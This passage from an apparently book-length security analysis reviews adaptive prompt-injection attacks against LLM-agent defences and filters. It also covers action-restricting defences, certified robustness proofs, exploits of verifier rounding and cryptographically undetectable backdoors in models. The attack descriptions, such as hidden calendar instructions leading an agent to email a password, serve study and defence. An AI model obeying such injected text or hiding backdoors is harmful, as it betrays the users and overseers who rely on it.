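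"The Attacker Moves Second" tests 12 recent defences, chosen to cover a range of approaches. Three change the model's prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording that its developers optimised against known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters, separate classifiers that screen text for signs of an attack. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a hidden check. MELON runs the model again with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model takes the same actions, the untrusted text probably caused them.

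The researchers could attack with gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search or human attackers, and for each defence they used whichever they thought most likely to work. In the evolutionary search, one language model proposed variations on earlier attempts and another graded the results, for up to 800 attempts per scenario. Most of these tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an AI agent handles email, messages and travel bookings. Each of the 80 scenarios combined a user's task with an attacker's goal.

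The table gives results for seven of the defences protecting Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The fixed test used AgentDojo's standard attack, which never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence.

| Defence | Gemini, fixed test | Gemini, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
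| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The adaptive attacks did about as well against the other five defences. They succeeded against MetaSecAlign in 96 percent of scenarios, against RPO in 98 percent of tests, and against Circuit Breakers and StruQ every time. With Data Sentinel, the attackers got the model to do their task instead of the user's, and it did so with over 80 percent accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

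Nasr and colleagues summarise their results as a jump from near zero to above 90 percent for most defences. That fairly describes the gap between what the developers had reported and what the new attacks achieved, but the detailed results are more mixed. The paper's text gives attacks on MetaSecAlign a 2 percent success rate on the fixed test, while its table gives 5 percent, probably because the lower figure comes from MetaSecAlign's developers and the higher one from a new measurement. The difference is minor beside the 96 percent that the new attacks reached. The text also says that fixed attacks succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1 percent of the time. In the table, that figure is for Spotlighting added to MetaSecAlign, a model that already had its own defence. On Gemini, the same fixed attack got past Spotlighting 28 percent of the time, barely less than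 with no defence. A fixed test on Gemini would already have shown that Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor were weak. Gemini went from a perfect score on the fixed test to a bad one under the new attacks only when it was defended by PIGuard or MELON.

The fixed test was even more misleading for GPT-5 Mini. With no added defence, the model had a perfect score on that test, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75 percent of scenarios. Spotlighting cut that rate to 47 percent and PIGuard cut it to 49 percent, although the researchers expect that a larger search budget would overcome these gains. On Gemini, PIGuard was the most resistant defence, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it.

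In tests of MELON on the open model Llama 3.3, the search succeeded in 76 percent of scenarios without information about how the defence works. The rate rose to 95 percent when the researchers supplied MELON's published description, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle.

They also held a public contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and 20,000 dollars in prizes. Competitors wrote hidden instructions for an agent and watched how it responded, without knowing which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Competitors eventually beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both competitors and the automated search attempted, competitors as a group succeeded in all 29 and the search in 69 percent. This comparison favours the competitors because it counts a success by any of them but gives the search a single run. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in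 75 percent.

Most individual submissions failed, however. Only 0.4 percent succeeded against MELON on one version of Gemini, compared with 11.1 percent against the same model with no defence. MELON cut the success rate per attempt by a factor of about 28. But if an attacker made 500 independent attempts, each with a 0.4 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 87 percent.

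### Defences that restrict what a system may do

The 12 defences all depend on a model to recognise an attack or resist it. Another approach is to assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and to limit what the model can do when that happens. A separate program between the model and its tools checks each action against a set of rules. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's appointments, and one calendar entry contains a hidden instruction to email a password to a stranger. The model may obey, but if the rules for this task allow only reading the calendar, the program blocks the email. The attacker then has to reach the goal through permitted actions or get the rules changed.

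Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL and similar systems, which plan the agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because their own attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios. They note that such defences suit only some kinds of task. CaMeL's developers reported no successful injections of the kind it is meant to stop, and it completed 77 percent of tasks under attack, compared with 84 percent for an agent without it.

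In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Narisetty, Kore and colleagues at a security company tried an adaptive attack on Progent, a system that restricts which tools an agent may use and how. A language model writes and updates Progent's rules, so they designed their attack to persuade that model to allow the harmful action. They used Progent to protect a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in three AgentDojo settings and averaged each result over three runs.

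| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Adapting the attacks did not raise their average success rate, a very different result from that for the 12 learned defences, but the evidence is thin. The team tried only one hand-written style of attack and no automated search. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that making the instruction look harmless to the model that writes the rules may also have made the agent less likely to follow it. If so, the low rate partly reflects a weak attack. The workspace setting could not test Progent, because the agent ignored the attacks there even without it.

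In banking, the adaptive attack succeeded about twice as often as the standard one. The increase of 1.8 points is larger than either standard deviation the researchers report (0.7 and 1.3 points), although they dismiss it as within one standard deviation. With eight user tasks per setting, each rate depends on only a few successful attacks, so both this increase and the drop in Slack may still be due to chance. The study has not been peer reviewed, and the researchers' company builds security tools on this approach. Progent's developers had earlier reported similar success rates, between 0.5 and 4.2 percent, for adaptive attacks on a stronger model.

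The protection also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed under the standard attack from 45 to 27 percent, and the defended runs needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Restrictions on actions can't stop injected text from distorting a summary that the user then believes. They also work poorly for requests such as "read this email and, if it's a meeting request, add it to my calendar", where untrusted text has to influence what the agent does.

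Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, combined both approaches in one system and reported their results separately. Fixed code decides which actions are allowed, and a proof shows that untrusted text cannot change that decision. A carefully instructed language model cleans the untrusted text, but no proof covers this step. Under adaptive attack, the fixed code held, while the cleaning stage's failure rate roughly doubled, from 6 to 13 percent. The 12 defences declined much more, but this result comes from one researcher's test of his own system.

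Other tests in 2026 continued the older pattern. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, attacked agents that use websites on people's behalf. They built 360 pages with innocent-looking pop-ups that lead somewhere harmful, and let an automated attacker revise each page for up to ten rounds. On average, the attacks succeeded 91.87 percent of the time across ten defence set-ups for agents that see only screenshots, and 91.99 percent across 11 for agents that can also read the page's code. The defences included filters, warnings to the agent, and a guard that judges whether each action fits the user's request. That guard has to interpret the situation, partly from a screenshot that may not show where a button leads. Checking actions is therefore not enough to make a defence comparable to Progent or CaMeL, whose strength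 depends on fixed rules that the attacker's text cannot influence.

### What to expect of a new defence

The following summary combines the four large re-evaluations to show how often learned defences have survived expert attack, which is useful to know when a new one reports a near-perfect score. A defence counts as failed if it turned out much weaker than its developers had claimed.

| Study | Defences tested | How the researchers chose them | Failed |
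|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 10 | All from the first seven papers on detecting adversarial examples | 10 |
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 | All those at one conference that claimed to withstand a fully informed attacker, without a proof | 7 |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 | Accepted at leading conferences, picked for variety | 13 |
| Nasr and colleagues | 12 | Recent, picked for variety | 12 |

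Of the 44 defences, 42 failed. Laplace's rule would give the next defence a 93 percent chance of failing too, but it wrongly treats the 44 as a random sample. Researchers tend to attack defences they expect to break, and failed attacks are less likely to be published. Nasr and colleagues openly left out systems that would have resisted their attacks. All three make the observed failure rate higher than the rate for defences in general. But most of the 44 had passed review at good conferences, so they may well have been better than the average product.

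Selection alone can hardly explain the pattern. The two oldest studies are the least affected by it, because the researchers tested nearly every defence in a category instead of choosing targets, and 17 of those 19 defences failed. Tramèr and colleagues did choose their 13 targets, but they did so before attacking any of them and reported every result.

The failures were not independent, however. Seven of the defences from 2018 shared one fault, and Nicholas Carlini is an author of all four studies. The count is therefore better evidence of what some of the field's best attackers can do than of what an ordinary criminal would achieve. Most of the failures also involved image classifiers attacked by someone with full access to the model.

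A reasonable starting estimate is that a learned defence has roughly a nine in ten chance of proving much weaker than claimed if experts attack it with good access and ample time. A good result on a fixed test should hardly change this estimate, since most of the defences that failed had one. An adaptive test by the defence's own developers deserves only somewhat more weight. None of the 13 defences from 2020 survived, and if they were a random sample of defences that had passed such a test, a true survival rate of 21 percent would have produced that result only 5 percent of the time. AgentShield was also tested by its own developers, who wrote the 48 attacks they used. If outsiders made a serious attempt to break the defence, failed, and reported how hard they tried, that would justify a larger change. The estimate does not apply to defences that enforce fixed rules or come with a proof,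 for which there are too few independent tests to calculate a rate.

### Budgets, and harm outside the laboratory

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Their search needed little of its budget, which weakens the objection that such an attacker makes failure almost inevitable. In the scenarios where it succeeded, the median number of attempts ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence. The attack in Go took more computing. Against the program trained over nine rounds, the new attacker needed about 500 days of computing on one data-centre graphics processor to win 60 percent of games at a modest search depth. A hobbyist would not pay for that, but anyone who later learns the trick can use it for free.

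When a defence only slows attackers down, the number of attempts they can make also matters. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, under adaptive prompt injection in coding tasks. Attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. Had the attempts been independent, a hundred would have succeeded about 99 percent of the time, so some of the attacker's goals must have been much harder to reach than others. The single-attempt rate is more relevant to a company that can block an account after three suspicious attempts, while the hundred-attempt rate is more relevant if an attacker can practise on a copy of the product.

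These experiments harmed no one, because AgentDojo is a simulation and Zhang and colleagues used imitation websites, invented passwords and harmless files. They counted a fake login page as successful once the agent typed anything into it. A real thief would need a working password, a way to get the page in front of the victim's agent, and some use for the account afterwards. Real attackers may also get less feedback than the automated search did. The search had access to the agent's responses and, in some tests, the filter's confidence score, but someone who sends a malicious email to a stranger usually sees neither.

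That obstacle is smaller than it looks, because an attacker can often develop the attack on a different system. Zhang and colleagues found that pages that had fooled one agent also fooled others without further changes, and the Go trick worked on programs that its inventors had not trained against. Laboratory success rates do not show how often people actually do this to products in use.

Many attackers don't adapt and simply copy what has worked before. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against such attackers. The fixed-test rate may be the better guide to how well a defence will stop them, until somebody publishes a new attack that they can copy.

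## What a mathematical proof rules out

Even after a good adaptive test, a better attacker may find something the testers missed. A proof can remove that doubt for a stated set of inputs. This mathematical guarantee, called a certificate, means that no input in the set, even one nobody has tried, changes the system's output. The certificate doesn't cover inputs outside the set, and it applies to a real product only if the product behaves as the mathematics assumes.

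### One calculation for infinitely many inputs

Suppose a scanner gives every picture a score and accepts those that score above zero. Its designers built it so that the scores of two pictures never differ by more than the distance between them. If a picture scores −0.7, every picture less than 0.7 units away must score below zero, so the scanner rejects them all. This one calculation covers infinitely many pictures if a pixel can take any value between black and white.

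The greatest rate at which a function's output can change is its Lipschitz constant, L, after the 19th-century German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting certificate for a classifier that scores several possible answers and picks the highest:

radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

The √2 accounts for the highest score falling while the next-highest score rises. With L = 1 and a gap of 1.4 between the scores, the radius is 1.4/√2, or about 0.99. The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, where black is 0 and white is 1.

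Developers of an ordinary network don't know its Lipschitz constant. They can get an upper limit by multiplying the constants of its layers, but this is usually far too high. Twenty layers that could each double a change give a limit of 2^20, about a million, which makes the certified radius too small to be useful. Designers who want certificates therefore constrain each layer so that it can't enlarge a change, which keeps L at 1 or below. They also train the network to leave large gaps between the scores, because otherwise the certified radii would be correct but close to zero.

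### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides a certificate for a classifier that nobody designed with one in mind. It treats the classifier as a sealed box and works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier on each noisy copy and count the answers.
3. Return the most common answer.
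4. From the counts, calculate a lower limit p_A on the probability of that answer and an upper limit p_B on the probability of any other.
5. Calculate the radius within which the most common answer cannot change.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this radius is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a normally distributed quantity has a 90 percent chance of being less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. If the vote is 99 percent to 1 percent instead, the radius is 1.16.

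The formula works because an attacker who alters the picture moves every noisy copy by the same distance. If the move is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds of copies overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out that, when there are two possible answers, the classifier that would lose the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Its winning share falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − distance/σ). In the example with a 90 percent vote, a change of 0.3 could reduce the share to 75 percent at worst, and 0.64 could reduce it to 50 percent, where the answer might flip. They also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

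Developers must estimate p_A by sampling, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level. The rule of three works better here than in tests of attacks, because the defender draws the noise and can make the draws independent. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, p_A is at least 99.7 percent with 95 percent confidence, which gives a radius of 1.37 at σ = 0.5. If all of 100,000 copies agree, the radius is 2.01, so a hundred times as much computing extends it by less than half.

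Noise also makes pictures harder to classify. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right with a certificate that reaches a given radius. Cohen and colleagues reported certified accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy of the same classifier without an attack |
|---|---|---|
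| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Within a radius of 1, an attacker could change one pixel from black to white, 100 pixels by 25 of the 255 brightness levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

### Checking every case in a small network

Exact verification determines whether any input in the set changes the answer. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Consider a tiny network whose only input, x, is a change in brightness between −1 and 1:

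a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), score = 1.5 − a − b

The network rejects the input if the score is positive, and the designer wants to prove that it rejects every x in the range.

A quick method bounds each unit separately. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so the score lies between −0.5 and 1.5, a range too wide to prove that the network rejects every x. An exact verifier splits the problem according to which unit is active. If x is zero or more, then a = x and b = 0, so the score is 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. If x is negative, then a = 0 and b = −x, so the score is 1.5 + x, which is also at least 0.5. The network therefore rejects every x. The quick method failed because it allowed for both units reaching 1 at once, which no input can cause.

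Two cases were enough here, but a network with 100 such units could have up to 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. Verifiers can rule out many of them without checking each one, but Brau and colleagues cite a proof that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every network as networks grow. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues wrote that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units. Most verifiers now use refined versions of the quick method, which in theory never certify a network wrongly but often return "unknown" for stable networks.

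### How far certificates reach in 2026

Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit used to be small, mostly with 32 million parameters or fewer, and they improved little when developers enlarged them. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained such networks with one to two billion parameters. They report certified accuracy on ImageNet up to 8 percent higher than that of earlier networks of this kind at a radius of 1, and the gains had not levelled off at the largest size. These certificates also need only one run of the network, whereas smoothing needs many. Certificates are therefore no longer limited to toy networks, though the radii remain small.

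Language models are harder to certify. Nearly all of them are transformers, which rely on attention, an operation in which the input helps determine its own weighting. Standard attention has no Lipschitz constant, because there is no limit to how fast its output can change as its input changes. Some modified versions have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of the older image networks.

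Some certificates for text cover a different set of inputs. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) cites erase-and-check, a method that guards against attackers who add a limited number of words or word fragments to a harmful prompt. It removes pieces of the prompt in many ways and blocks the prompt if a safety filter flags any of the shortened versions. If the attacker stayed within the limit, one of those versions is the original harmful prompt. The guarantee holds only if the filter recognises the original as harmful, and it does not cover an attacker who rephrases the prompt.

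### Inputs outside the stated set

A certificate for small pixel changes covers few of the attacks that people have made on face scanners. Suppose an attacker wears patterned glasses that change 2,000 colour values in the picture by 100 brightness levels each. The altered picture is about 17.5 units from the original, far beyond the radii in the table. A mask or a synthetic face may be even further from any picture the developers certified.

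Brau and colleagues also stress that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a scanner mistakes a picture of a silicone mask for its owner's face, a certificate for that picture guarantees that the scanner will make the same mistake on slightly altered versions of it.

Still, certificates cover the kind of small alterations that broke most defences for image classifiers between 2017 and 2020. A valid certificate would have ruled out every such attack within its radius.

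### When the computer's arithmetic differs from the proof

Most proofs about networks use exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the standard 64-bit format, a computer that adds 1 to 10^16 gets 10^16 again, because the format has no room for the last digit. If it then subtracts 10^16, it gets 0, although it would have gotten the correct answer, 1, by subtracting first. A network and its verifier can therefore get different results from the same calculation if they perform the steps in a different order.

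Attackers can exploit such differences. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found pictures that an exact verifier had declared safe from small alterations, but for which an alteration within the allowed distance changed the running network's answer. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Dániel Zombori and colleagues built a network with a hidden trigger that exploited rounding, and the verifier failed to detect it. Changing the network's parameters very slightly disabled that particular trick.

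These failures came from verifiers that ignored rounding or handled it carelessly. A verifier can instead calculate how large the rounding errors could get and subtract them from the guarantee, though this makes it slower and shrinks the certified radius. But developers also take shortcuts during training. Hu and colleagues' certificates depend on matrices that preserve lengths exactly, but their method saves time by updating these matrices with an approximation. The errors build up, so the method replaces each matrix with the nearest length-preserving one after every pass through the training data. The computer still rounds the numbers in the corrected matrix when it stores them, so the finished network meets the theorem's conditions closely but not exactly.

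### A proved kernel and a processor flaw

A well-known gap between a proof and a machine comes from ordinary software. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of memory. In 2013, Toby Murray and colleagues published a proof that seL4 prevents programs from learning information that the security policy forbids them to know. The kernel has 8,700 lines of code and its proof has 200,000 (Böhme, 2024, *Guarantees in Security*).

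In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a flaw in most modern processors. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and starts running them early. It discards the results if the guess is wrong, but the discarded work can still affect how long later operations take. An attacker who measures those times can work out secret data. The proof's model of seL4 did not include such timing differences, so seL4 could satisfy every condition in the proof and still leak secrets on a real processor.

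Spectre refuted the claim that seL4 machines keep secrets, but the theorem remained true. Herley and van Oorschot explain how this can happen in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*. A theorem follows from its axioms, so no observation can refute it, whereas a claim about a machine generalises from observations and may be refuted by the next one. People can find out whether a proof's assumptions fit a particular machine only by examining that machine. Newton's laws, for instance, predict how things fall in a vacuum. The same mathematics works well for a brick dropped through air and badly for a feather.

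Böhme uses seL4 as one of 25 examples in a theory of why security guarantees fail. He divides the reasons into three groups. The people who write the guarantee may leave out a property that turns out to matter, or define it too narrowly. Their model may rest on false assumptions or omit details of the real system. The guarantee also depends on tools, suppliers and incentives that nobody has proved anything about. Timing belongs to the first group, because seL4 needed running times that do not depend on secrets and nobody had listed this as a requirement. Even now, a complete definition of that requirement would have to cover every processor feature that might affect timing, including future ones.

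A proof's assumptions can fail even when the people who write it know about them. Böhme describes a study of two processor designs for protecting sensitive programs, both with security proofs. The researchers identified nine assumptions behind the proofs, including that all components use the same key size, and showed how to attack the designs by violating each assumption.

Böhme concludes that we must generally assume that any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws. That may be a sensible rule for a defender, but his examples show only that a guarantee can fail in many ways, not that at least one of these failures occurs in every system. He also cites theorems by Kurt Gödel and Henry Rice about the limits of formal reasoning. Rice's theorem shows that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of behaviour. People can still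 prove that a particular program has such a property, as they did for seL4, which Böhme counts among the most secure systems ever built. He recommends that developers try to attack a system after they have proved it secure, and use each successful attack to correct the proof's assumptions.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a buyer who inspects a network for signs of tampering, instead of proving it safe, can miss what a dishonest supplier has done. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications, and the company adds a backdoor, a secret way to change the classifier's answer. Anyone who pays the company can then get a loan by altering a few digits of the application, such as the last digits of the amount.

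One of their constructions uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature check to the classifier. If one part of the application is a valid signature of the rest, the check changes the answer. The bank can run as many test applications as it likes, but without the key it has no practical way to find even one that triggers the backdoor. This works for any classifier if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they do, though nobody has proved it. An expert who examined the code might notice the signature check, but still couldn't trigger the backdoor.

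Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has every parameter and all the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network that computes many randomly chosen waves of the input and learns only how to combine them. The company follows the prescribed training method exactly, except that it secretly chooses the "random" numbers that set the waves so that adding a certain pattern to any input reverses the answer. An inspector would have to solve a problem about high-dimensional grids to tell these numbers from truly random ones. That problem is thought to be too hard for any computer, and some modern encryption relies on it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar backdoor, based on a different unproved assumption, for a small ReLU network.

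These results imply that if an honest training method produced a network with no adversarial examples, a dishonest trainer could produce one in which every input had an adversarial example, and no efficient test could tell the two apart. They do not show that any existing product has a backdoor or that accidental weaknesses are impossible to find. The strongest result covers only small networks with one hidden layer, and no one yet knows whether such a backdoor would survive the further training that most networks receive.

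The results also do not rule out removing a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that smoothing a classifier with noise limits the effect of small changes to the input, even if a malicious company built the classifier. A company that knows how much noise the buyer will use can plant a backdoor that needs a larger change. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes other cases in which a buyer can provably weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it. These methods depend on properties of the correct answers, which the attacker does not control.

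Whether a backdoor can be cryptographically hidden also depends on how the attacker plants it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) covers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the secret trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. This rules out a cryptographically hidden backdoor of this type, but it assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and getting them may be the hardest part in practice.

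### What Gödel's theorem does not show about filters

Apostol Vassilev of NIST has argued that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every harmful prompt. The main theorem of his 2025 paper, *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, states that no checker can verify every truth about forbidden prompts. The theorem adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

The proof concerns the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so the statement must be true of some prompts. Suppose a program searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker confirms the statement for some x, and then outputs that x. This program can be short, because the only part that grows with n is n itself. If n is a million, writing it down takes 20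 bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, then a program of 10,020 bits would output a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million. This is a contradiction, so a reliable checker can never confirm the statement for any prompt, although it is true of some.

The unprovable statement is about the length of programs that output a prompt. A filter does not need to know this to decide whether the prompt is harmful. Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any policy, but the proof does not support this. A filter that refuses every prompt is a counterexample, because it is fixed and no harmful prompt can get past it, although it is useless. A theorem about practical filters would have to show that none can block all harmful prompts while letting through most harmless ones. The failure of 12 recent defences under adaptive attack is much better evidence that today's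 filters have gaps.

Vassilev points out that his proof gives attackers no method for finding such prompts, and he advises defenders to keep updating their guardrails. Majumdar and Chavan accept his conclusion about fixed guardrails but show that it does not rule out protection through repeated repair.

### Fewer things to doubt

A proof replaces doubts about inputs with doubts about assumptions. Without a proof, the buyer of a face matcher has to worry about every possible picture. Once a given picture has a certificate, the remaining questions are whether an attacker is limited to changes within the certified radius, whether the original decision was right, whether the program computes the function in the proof, and whether the hardware works as the proof requires. Engineers can investigate each question, and one answer may apply to many inputs.

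The shorter list also helps when something goes wrong. Spectre exposed a gap in seL4's guarantee, but the proof still ruled out every leak within its model, and developers could see that the model left out timing. A vendor with only a test that found no attacks learns much less from a successful attack, because the test gives no reason to think that similar attacks will fail.

How much a proof helps depends on whether its assumptions are realistic, and the theorem that limits wolves in biometric matchers relies on an unrealistic assumption.

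## How long attacks stay undiscovered

Most learned systems have no proof of security against realistic attacks, so their developers try to find attacks and fix the weaknesses behind them before anyone can exploit them. How much protection this gives depends on how fast the developers find attacks, compared with how many there are and how hard other people are searching.

### Repairing a fixed list of attacks

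Majumdar and Chavan model this work as a series of rounds. A system starts with N attacks that work. In each round, testers have at least a probability ε of finding any particular attack that still works, and the developers repair everything the testers find. An attack therefore survives t rounds with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^t. The chance that at least one of the N attacks survives cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, so

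P(any attack remains after t rounds) ≤ N(1 − ε)^t

Suppose there are 1,000 attacks and ε is 0.01. The developers need 986 rounds to be 95 percent sure that none remains, which is nearly 19 years at one round a week. The right-hand side is also an upper limit on the expected number of attacks left, and after 100 rounds that limit is still 366. A simpler formula in the same paper, t ≥ ln(N/δ)/ε, where δ is the accepted chance of failure, gives 991 rounds instead of 986.

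The number of rounds depends much more on ε than on N. With a million attacks instead of 1,000, the developers would need 1,673 rounds, but with ε at 0.001 they would need 9,899. In practice ε and N are linked. If each of 1,000 attacks has a 1 percent chance of turning up, the testers find ten in the first round on average. To keep the same ε with a million attacks, they would have to find an average of 10,000 in that round.

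Repairing every attack takes far fewer rounds when each repair stops many attacks at once. If each round turns up one attack, drawn at random from 1,000, and a repair stops only that attack, repairing all of them takes about 7,485 rounds on average. If the attacks instead fall into 20 families of 50, and each repair stops a whole family, the average is 72 rounds. Such repairs can be hard to make in a learned system. For example, training the Go program KataGo on one attack left it open to variations of that attack.

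### What the bound takes for granted

The testers must keep a real chance of finding every remaining attack, though that chance may shrink slowly over time. Suppose they lose interest, so that their chance of finding a certain attack is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. The attack survives n rounds with probability 1/(n + 1), so they will find it eventually. If the chances are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the attack has a 50 percent chance of surviving forever. An organisation can have a similar problem if it has a good method but seldom uses it. A team with a 10 percent chance of finding an attack adds only half a percentage point to ε if it takes part in one round out of twenty.

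Repairs must also work and keep working. If half of them fail, the number of rounds rises from 986 to 1,976. Majumdar and Chavan cite research in which further training disrupted a language model's safety training, so an update that stops one attack might make an old one work again. Keeping the old attack in a test suite helps only if someone runs the tests and acts on the failures.

Finally, the list of attacks must stay the same, which is doubtful for systems whose abilities keep growing. For instance, when developers let a language model read longer prompts, attackers can fill a prompt with many examples that steer the model towards forbidden behaviour. If the set of possible inputs grows without limit, Majumdar and Chavan can prove only that the developers will eventually repair each particular attack. If developers work through an endless list in order, repairing one attack per round,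 they will repair the millionth attack in the millionth round, but some attacks will remain after every round. The original conclusion holds again if the developers stop allowing longer prompts and adding new tools, since the list is then finite.

Even when the bound holds, it does not cover harm done during the search, and some attacks come to the developers' attention only because a criminal has used them. In a second model, Majumdar and Chavan let an attacker and a defender race to find the same flaw. If the attacker finds it at rate a and the defender at rate m, the attacker gets there first with probability

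a/(a + m)

A defender who searches ten times as fast as the attacker loses the race to a flaw one time in eleven. With 20 such flaws and independent races, the attacker would win at least one about 85 percent of the time. The defender can also reduce what the attacker gains from winning by repairing the damage quickly. In this model, the attacker stops searching once the product of the defender's discovery and repair rates reaches a threshold, which rises with the value of a successful attack and falls with the cost of searching.

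### Paddy and Brian

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Ross Anderson, 2001) gives a much more extreme example of this imbalance. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer. Brian works for the British Army and has to find Paddy's way in first. The computer runs a large product with a million bugs, each of which would take one tester a billion hours to find on average. Paddy has a day job and can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, commercial laboratories and foreign allies, which together give him ten million hours of testing a year.

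With a million bugs to find, a tester finds one about every thousand hours, so Paddy finds about one in his first year. In the same year, Brian finds about 10,000 in ten million hours of testing. That is 1 percent of the total, so he has a 1 percent chance of having found Paddy's. Anderson writes that Brian finds 100,000 bugs and has a 10 percent chance, but on Anderson's own inputs both figures are ten times too high.

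The correction strengthens the argument. Anderson expected Brian to find Paddy's first bug within ten years, by which time Paddy would have found nine more. With the corrected figures, Brian has less than a 10 percent chance of finding that first bug within ten years.

Anderson considered the objection that perhaps only 1 percent of bugs threaten security. Paddy would then need about 100 helpers, but their 100,000 hours would still be a hundredth of Brian's. Anderson also suggested that defenders might overcome this disadvantage if one repair removed a whole class of bugs, as when a new compiler prevents a common programming mistake, or if engineers made the security-critical part of the system small enough to search thoroughly. He did not expect the smaller security-critical part any time soon, because it would make applications harder to develop.

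The example depends on the product having a vast number of bugs that are each very hard to find. Suppose it had only 1,000 bugs, and each took a million hours to find. Paddy would still find about one bug a year at first. But by the end of the first year, Brian would have a 99.995 percent chance of having found any particular bug, and about a 95 percent chance of having found them all.

Paddy's first success therefore doesn't show which kind of product he is attacking. If the developers fix the bugs Brian reports, a product with 1,000 bugs soon has none left for Paddy to find, but in a product with a million, his chance of finding another hardly changes.

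### Does searching use up the flaws?

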